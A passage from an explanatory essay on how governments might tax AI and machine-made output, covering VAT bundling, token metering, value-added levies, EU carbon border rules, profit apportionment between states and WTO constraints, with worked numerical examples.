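The division makes no difference under a single rate, but if AI is taxed at a higher rate, the company saves $1.65 a month on each customer by changing two numbers on the invoice. A luxury rate creates the same opportunity for goods unrelated to AI, since a seller could offer a yacht at a modest price with a very expensive maintenance contract.

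European VAT law often treats a bundle as one supply and applies the rate of its main element. This stops the seller from inventing separate prices for the parts, but a great deal of money then depends on which element counts as the main one. In a bundle of a word processor and an AI assistant, the main element would have been the word processor ten years ago, but it may soon be the assistant.

Measuring output in tokens avoids relying on the invoice. If the assistant processes two million tokens a month and similar tokens sell for $2 per million, their value is $4, and the tax at Casar's 2 percent rate is 8 cents, however the company divides its price. The state would have to take on the metering and auditing that Irwin and colleagues describe. It would also need a current market price for every kind of model, including small ones that run on the customer's own phone and send no usage data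 to anyone.

### Machines that work for their owner

A newspaper that translates articles with its own AI model doesn't sell an AI service. Cuban's tax would not cover such cases, since it exempts open-source models and AI that runs on people's own devices. A large company could then avoid the tax by downloading a free model and running it on its own servers.

Casar's bill tries to close this gap by making the company that deploys a freely available model pay the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. This rule is easy to apply when a company dismisses 50 translators and announces that AI will do their work. It is much harder to apply if the company keeps its translators, doubles its output and stops hiring, because officials would have to estimate how many people it would otherwise have employed. Irwin and colleagues suggest tracking advanced chips through an international register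 so that officials at least know who can run large models, though the register would not show what the models are doing.

A VAT on the newspaper avoids these questions. The state taxes the subscription price, which includes whatever the translations are worth to readers. A luxury rate on the finished good does not bring the questions back, since the rate depends on what the reader buys and not on how the publisher made it.

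The VAT works less well where the final product is exempt, as hospital care and many banking services are in most countries with a VAT. An exempt hospital cannot reclaim the tax on what it buys. With a 20 percent VAT, a diagnostic AI service priced at $1 million costs the hospital $1.2 million. If the hospital instead spends $600,000 on computers and electricity and $400,000 on its own technicians, it pays VAT only on the $600,000 and saves $80,000. To remove this incentive to do the work in-house, the state could tax hospital care and compensate patients, or charge VAT on the estimated value of the work the hospital does for itself. That value is difficult to estimate because the work has no sale price. Transfers between branches of one company in different countries do have invoiced prices, but the company sets those prices itself.

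Senator Sanders's bill would instead require the largest AI companies to hand over half their stock in a single payment, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. If a company profits from AI output that it gives away, bundles or uses internally, its shares rise in value, so the state does not have to measure that output. But such a tax reaches only the companies the law names, and it cannot distinguish luxuries from necessities because it does not depend on what households buy.

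### A robot that cooks at home

When a household's own robot cooks dinner, the household gets a machine-made service without buying one. Similarly, someone who owns and lives in a $300,000 flat receives housing that might cost a tenant $12,000 a year, without paying rent. Most countries do not tax this benefit, although they tax a landlord's rent on an identical flat. If two owners moved into each other's flats and paid each other rent, both would have taxable income even though their housing was no better than before.

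An income tax would treat the robot the same way. A company that rents out cooking robots pays tax on its profits, while a household that owns one gets the same meals and has no income to report. The state could estimate the robot's yearly rental value and add it to the household's income. Switzerland has long done this for homes, which can be valued by comparison with thousands of similar rented flats. But voters still disliked paying tax on money they never received, and in September 2025 they chose to abolish the tax.

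Taxing the purchase of a robot avoids the need to estimate the value of its work, because the price already reflects the work the buyer expects from it. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 and cooks 5,000 meals before it wears out, which is $4 per meal. A 10 percent tax on the purchase adds 40 cents per meal, the same as a 10 percent tax on a cooking service that charges $4. Many countries tax new homes this way, charging VAT when the builder sells them.

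Taxing the purchase of a robot does not exactly match taxing its output. If a free software update later doubles what the robot can do, the state collects no tax on the improvement. The tax also misses robots bought before it began. Paying the whole tax in advance is harder for a household that has to borrow to buy the robot. These problems seem smaller than the difficulty of having officials value the dinners a robot makes.

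Taxing different goods at different rates disturbs the match much more. Suppose a restaurant charges $15 for a meal whose ingredients cost $5.

| Tax rates | Tax on the home-cooked meal | Tax on the restaurant meal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on everything | $0.90 | $1.50 |
| Ingredients 0%, robot 10%, restaurant 25% | $0.40 | $3.75 |
| Ingredients 0%, robot 25%, restaurant 25% | $1.00 | $3.75 |

With one rate, both meals are taxed at 10 percent. With a luxury rate on restaurants, a household that can afford the robot can turn untaxed groceries into restaurant-quality food and pay about a tenth of the tax on the restaurant meal. Rich households will probably buy such robots first, so they would be the first to escape a tax meant for them. Raising the rate on the robot would remove only part of the difference in tax, and it would make the machine more expensive for a disabled person who needs it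 to cook plain food.

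## Apportioning output between machines, firms and countries

Hardly any product comes from machines alone. People run the machines, other firms supply the parts, and the customer may live in another country. A tax on what machines contribute therefore needs rules for dividing a product's value between machines and workers, among firms, and among countries.

### When a worker and a machine need each other

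Suppose a worker and a machine together make goods worth $100 a day, and neither can make anything alone. If each one's contribution is what the firm would lose without it, each contributes $100, for a total of $200, but there is only $100 to divide. An equal split would be simple, but nothing about the work makes it more accurate than a 70–30 split.

Economists usually apportion joint output between labour and machinery by measuring how output changes when a firm uses slightly more of either. Suppose a bakery's output doubles when it doubles both, and rises by 0.3 percent when it uses 1 percent more labour alone. Output must then rise by about 0.7 percent with 1 percent more machinery. If the bakery pays for each input at the value of what its last unit adds, wages equal 30 percent of the value of output and payments for machinery equal the other 70 percent. The method fails if every machine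 needs exactly one operator, because a second operator adds nothing and removing the only one stops production. It also assumes that firms have no power to hold down wages or raise prices.

Tax law would therefore need a convention. Suppose a robot bakery and a craft bakery sell the same number of loaves and each add $2.00 of value per loaf. The robot bakery pays 50 cents of that in wages, and the craft bakery pays $1.50. A 10 percent tax on the machines' part could work in several ways.

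| What counts as the machines' part | Robot bakery pays | Craft bakery pays |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's value added minus its wages | 15 cents | 5 cents |
| The industry average, here 50% of value added | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| All value added if wages are less than half of it, otherwise nothing | 20 cents | 0 cents |

Each convention raises 20 cents from one loaf of each kind, but the incentives differ. Subtracting wages from value added uses figures that firms already have, and it lowers a bakery's tax for every dollar spent on staff. However, it measures what staff are paid rather than how much of the work they do. If the robot bakery's staff win a raise of 20 cents per loaf and its prices stay the same, its tax falls by 2 cents per loaf even though staff and robots do the same work as before.

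Industry averages could come from input-output tables like the ones Hubmer used. A bakery could not lower its tax by rearranging its accounts, and officials would only have to know which industry it belongs to. But the tax would give the bakery little reason to keep a baker, because its own choices hardly affect the average. Industry averages therefore suit a tax meant to raise revenue better than one meant to protect jobs. They would also be out of date, since the US government produces its most detailed tables only every five years and publishes them several years after the period they cover.

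Firms just below a threshold have an incentive to hire idle staff, as in the earlier factory example, but the robot bakery would have to double its wage bill to avoid a 20-cent tax. A legislature could instead require a minimum number of working hours per product. It would then need separate minimums for bread, shoes and contracts, and if a baker learned to work twice as fast, her handmade loaves might be classed as machine-made.

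### The "machine tax" in Germany and Austria

In the late 1970s, wages began to fall as a share of national income in West Germany and Austria, which paid for social insurance mostly through contributions on wages. Herbert Ehrenberg, the German labour minister, started a debate about a "machine tax". Alfred Dallinger, the Austrian social affairs minister, took up the idea in 1983 without a detailed plan, according to *Die Wertschöpfungsabgabe als alternatives Instrument zur Finanzierung der sozialen Sicherung* (Schratzenstaller, Bach and colleagues, 2016).

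Dallinger wanted to base contributions on firms' value added instead of their wages, without raising more money. The levy would have applied equally to wages and to income from capital, so officials would not have had to work out how much of a firm's output came from workers and how much from machines. It would have removed a disadvantage for labour without creating one for machines. Opponents nevertheless campaigned against it as a "machine tax" and called Dallinger a machine-wrecker (Quart, 2020).

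Value added is larger than wages, so the levy could raise the same revenue at a lower rate. Schratzenstaller and colleagues list estimates from several Austrian studies.

| Employer payment to be replaced | Rate on wages | Equivalent rate on value added |
|---|---|---|
| Pension contributions, 1976 | 8.75% | 4.75% |
| Family benefit contributions, 1997 study | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| All employer contributions and payroll taxes, 2005 | 29.3% | 11.6% |

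At the rates in the last row, and ignoring the cap on insured wages, a firm pays less under the levy if wages exceed about 40 percent of its value added. The craft bakery's payment would fall from 44 to 23 cents per loaf, and the robot bakery's would rise from 15 to 23 cents.

The effects on whole industries were less like those of a machine tax. Manufacturing would have paid less in all four studies that Schratzenstaller and colleagues compare, and energy companies would have paid more. Three of the studies also found savings for hotels and restaurants. If firms had passed these changes on to customers, electricity, a necessity, would have cost more, and restaurant meals, a luxury, would have cost less.

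Even total value added is hard to measure consistently. Officials can subtract a firm's purchases from its output, or add up its wages, profits, interest, rent, depreciation and certain taxes. Both methods should give the same total, but one study found that replacing health contributions with a tax on value added required a rate of 1.8 percent under the first method and 2.6 percent under the second.

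Neither country adopted the levy. In Austria, Chancellor Christian Kern revived the debate, as Kontrast reports, and in 2016 supporters suggested a trial limited to family benefit contributions. In Germany, the labour ministry discussed the levy in 2015 and 2016 and commissioned a study. According to the study, the levy was likely to create jobs at first but later weaken competitiveness, productivity and growth, and indirect taxes seemed a better way to make capital contribute more. *Wertschöpfungsabgabe im Kontext der Sozialversicherungssysteme* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025) reports that the ministry knew of no major new findings since then. The Swiss government also saw no need to act. If social insurance ran short, it would turn to taxes on consumption, labour and capital income before introducing a new tax that might hold back productivity.

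Trade was one reason for the opposition. EcoAustria (2024) objects that the levy would raise the cost of Austrian goods at home and abroad while sparing imports. A VAT avoids this because it applies to imports and not to exports, but EU law forbids member states from adding a second tax that works like a VAT. Italy's regional business tax, IRAP, in its basic form covers profits, interest and staff costs. The European Court of Justice upheld it in 2006, partly because it was not proportional to the price of goods. This probably also makes such a levy hard to refund on exports, since trade rules allow refunds of taxes on products but not of taxes on a firm's profits or payroll.

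### Following machine value down the supply chain

If the state taxes machine value at one rate at every stage, each firm can pay tax on the machine value it adds without reporting that value to its customers. But if the rate depends on the final product, such as 25 percent for a yacht and zero for bread, the last seller needs to know the total machine value added at all stages. Each invoice in the supply chain for the $4.00 loaf would have to show the machine value added so far.

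| Firm | Price before tax | Capital's part at this stage | Running total on the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | $1.00 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Bakery | $3.00 | $1.50 | $2.10 |
| Shop | $4.00 | $0.30 | $2.40 |

VAT invoices are fairly reliable because, although the mill would like to report less tax, the bakery needs the full amount on the invoice to claim its credit. But nobody in the chain wants a high running total of machine value. If the mill writes 30 cents instead of 60, it loses nothing, and its customers pay less tax or can charge a lower price. To check the figure, an inspector would have to examine the mill's accounts and then those of the companies that supply its trucks and electricity.

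A firm with several products also has to divide the value of its machinery between them. Suppose a bakery's ovens account for $1,000 of machine value a week. Bread takes up 70 percent of the oven hours but brings in 40 percent of sales, and cakes account for the rest. If the state taxes the machine value of cakes at 25 percent and that of bread at zero, the bakery owes $75 when it divides the $1,000 by oven hours and $150 when it divides by sales. Both methods are reasonable, so the bakery will choose oven hours, which lowers its tax by assigning most of the machine value to bread, the necessity.

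The closest existing system is the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism, which charges importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity for the emissions from making those goods, to match what EU producers pay for theirs. The importer is legally responsible, but the emissions data comes from the foreign factory, where an independent verifier checks it, as the certification company SCS Global Services explains in *What EU Importers and Non-EU Manufacturers Need to Understand About CBAM Verification*.

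Importers without verified emissions figures can use default values, with a markup of 10 percent in 2026, 20 percent in 2027 and 30 percent in 2028. Suppose an importer buys 100 tonnes of steel with a default value of 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, and the carbon price is €80. Ignoring the adjustment for free allowances that EU producers still receive, the importer pays €16,000 without the markup, €17,600 with the 2026 markup and €20,800 with the 2028 markup. The rising markup gives factories more reason to measure their emissions.

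The first year shows how slowly such a system starts. *EU CBAM*, by the law firm CMS, reports that the charge began to accrue in January 2026 and that since April only authorised importers may bring in the goods. The European Commission (2026) did not publish its guidance for verifiers until 24 August, and an adviser told S&P Global that importers would probably be unable to use verified emissions in 2026. Importers can buy certificates from February 2027 and must file their first declarations by the end of September. ICAP reports that the Commission plans to review the default values in 2027 using the first year's data.

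A tax on machine value could use defaults too, but an industry average would be a poor choice. Suppose the average machine share is 50 percent and the default, with a 10 percent markup, is 55 percent. The craft bakery would prove that its share is only 25 percent, while the robot bakery would accept the default rather than reveal its true share of 75 percent. The state would do better to base the default on the most automated producers and let the others prove that they use more labour.

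Machine value would still be harder to prove than carbon emissions. An engineer can estimate a steelworks' emissions from its fuel and raw materials, but there is no such physical check on whether a payment to a factory owner was a wage or a profit. Emissions rules also have trouble with longer supply chains. The EU's carbon border charge began with basic materials, which gave firms a reason to import finished products instead. *EU industrial emissions fall as Commission outlines proposed CBAM extension* (Silva, 2026) describes a proposal to cover 180 more products made from steel and aluminium. A tax on machine value would need to cover nearly everything from the start.

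### Dividing a company's profit between states

A company that operates in several American states can owe corporate income tax in each of them. Under the traditional formula, a state taxes a part of the profit equal to the average of its shares of the company's property, payroll and sales. A state with 60 percent of the property, 50 percent of the payroll and 10 percent of the sales taxes

(60 + 50 + 10) / 3 = 40 percent of the profit.

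If the company automates so fully that it has no payroll anywhere, the usual solution is to drop the payroll factor and average the other two, so the state taxes (60 + 10) / 2 = 35 percent of the profit. If the law instead counted payroll as zero and still divided by three, this state would tax 23 percent, and all the states together would tax only two thirds of the profit.

Formulas that count employees may also speed up automation, as Christie warned when writing about robot taxes for the Brussels research organisation Bruegel in 2021. The effect depends on where the company automates. If it replaces all its workers in the example state and keeps the others, that state's share of the profit falls from 40 to 23 percent. The difference moves to the states where the remaining employees work, so the company pays less tax if those states have a lower rate and more if they have a higher one.

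Counting property does not solve the problem, because the formula traditionally covers only tangible property, which includes a data centre but not the AI model that runs in it. A company that rents all its AI over the internet may have little property of its own, which leaves only sales to count. Most US states now use sales alone for most companies, and under that rule the example state would tax just 10 percent of the profit.

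A formula can only divide the profit that tax law recognises. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A state entitled to tax 40 percent of their profit would therefore collect nothing, however many people in it use their chatbots.

### Taxing the sale where the customer is

Most countries tax each subsidiary of a multinational company on its own profit instead of using a formula to divide the group's profit. A subsidiary's profit depends on transfer prices, which are the prices that subsidiaries charge each other. Suppose a German subsidiary sells AI subscriptions for €100 million, spends €10 million in Germany and pays an Irish subsidiary €85 million for the right to use the model. Its German profit is €5 million. If the payment were €60 million, the profit would be €30 million.

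Under tax law, related companies must charge each other what unrelated companies would have agreed on, but AI companies rarely sell their best models outright, so there are few comparable prices. Officials therefore also look at where people develop, maintain and control the model. If AI systems take over more of that work, the location of the people doing it will be less useful for deciding where the profit belongs.

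Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government that the corporate income tax already fails for large multinationals. Taxing sales avoids transfer prices. To compare the methods, suppose a company has $100 million in sales and $20 million in profits. One place has 60 percent of its property, 50 percent of its payroll and customers who account for 10 percent of its sales.

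| Method | What the government there can tax |
|---|---|
| Formula with property, payroll and sales | $8 million of profit |
| Formula with property and sales | $7 million of profit |
| Formula with sales only | $2 million of profit |
| Tax on local sales | $10 million of sales |
| Transfer pricing | Whatever profit the local subsidiary reports |

Several countries have digital services taxes, which apply to large technology companies' revenue from local users. Britain introduced a 2 percent tax of this kind in 2020 for search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. Such a tax raises money even when the company reports a loss, but it can exceed the profit on a sale. Most of the companies that pay are American, and the United States treats these taxes as a trade issue. Canada dropped its own in June 2025 to restart trade talks with the United States.

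VAT creates less conflict because it applies to domestic and foreign sellers alike. An American company that sells a chatbot subscription to someone in France charges French VAT. It can determine the customer's country from the billing address, bank details or internet connection. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government that extending VAT to digital services not yet covered would be better than a new tax on AI.

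Chicago taxes cloud computing by treating it as a lease. A business that pays to use a provider's computers owes the city's tax on rented property, even if those computers are in another state. The rate was 11 percent in 2025 and rose to 15 percent in January 2026. A firm that also has offices elsewhere can pay tax on only its Chicago use. If 40 of its 100 users work there and all use the service equally, it pays tax on 40 percent of the bill.

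That method becomes less reliable when software, rather than employees, uses the service. If the firm replaces its 40 Chicago users with AI agents running in Iowa, the city will have trouble showing that any of the use takes place in Chicago. A tax on households' AI subscriptions stays workable for longer, because a household still has an address. Chicago's tax also falls on business inputs, so it can build up in prices along the supply chain.

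### Taxing imports because machines made them

A country that taxed only its own machine-made goods would give foreign factories an advantage, so it would want to tax imports too. *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* (Garg, 2026) describes the main obstacles, which are World Trade Organization (WTO) rules that require countries to treat all their trading partners equally and not to discriminate between imported and domestic goods.

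For taxes, this second rule comes from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which bars a country from taxing an import more than a "like" domestic product. Panels judge likeness mainly by a product's physical properties, its uses, its customs category and how buyers see it. Imas and Mandel found that being unique adds more value to human-made art prints than to AI-generated ones, which might help to distinguish the two kinds of print, but would not help to distinguish a machine-made bicycle from an identical handmade one.

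A GATT panel considered a similar case in 1992, when Canada challenged American tax breaks for small breweries. The panel reasoned that beer from a small brewery is like beer from a large one. A lower rate for small breweries would therefore break the rule even if small foreign breweries also qualified, because imported beer from a large brewery would still be taxed more than domestic beer from a small one. The same reasoning would count against a low rate for handmade goods.

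A machine share can also reflect differences in pay rather than in automation. Suppose two shirts each take $3 of machinery and one hour of work. The machine share of the shirt's value added is 60 percent if the worker earns $2 an hour in a poor country, and 13 percent if the worker earns $20 in a rich one. With a threshold of 50 percent, only the poor country's shirt counts as machine-made. A 10 percent tax on the machinery would be 30 cents on either shirt, but to apply it to imports, customs officers would need to know how the foreign factory operates.

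GATT allows exceptions for aims such as protecting health and conserving natural resources. It also lets countries restrict goods made by prison labour, but it has no exception for protecting jobs from machines. A country might appeal to the exception for public morals, since a WTO panel accepted in a 2017 case against Brazil that promoting social inclusion could fall under it. The panel still ruled against Brazil because its tax breaks were not necessary for that purpose.

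The EU's carbon charge has a stronger defence because emissions abroad also warm Europe, but it too is now in dispute. The WTO set up a panel on 25 September 2026 at Russia's request. Russia objects to the default values and to the EU's methods for calculating emissions, which it says discriminate by origin, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. It also argues that the free emissions allowances some EU companies receive are an export subsidy. EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia’s request* (2026) reports that the EU is confident that the charge and the allowances comply with WTO rules.

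The outcome of the dispute may not settle the legal question, because the WTO has not guaranteed a binding appeal process since December 2019 (EEAS, *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, 2026). Political pressure may matter more. The United States calls the EU's carbon border charge discriminatory (Euronews, *US probes EU carbon border tax over potential trade barriers*, 2026), and India opposes it too. The EU has nevertheless kept the charge, and on 1 December its governments and Parliament provisionally agreed to strengthen it (Council of the EU, *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026). A large market can evidently maintain such a charge during a dispute, but a small country that taxed machine-made imports would be much more exposed to retaliation.

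Taxing luxuries is safer under trade law than taxing production methods. In 1994 a GATT panel rejected a European complaint about the American luxury tax on cars that cost more than $30,000. The member countries never adopted the report, and later panels used a different test. But a customs officer can read a car's price on the invoice, and the tax applied to domestic and imported cars above the same threshold, regardless of how they were made.
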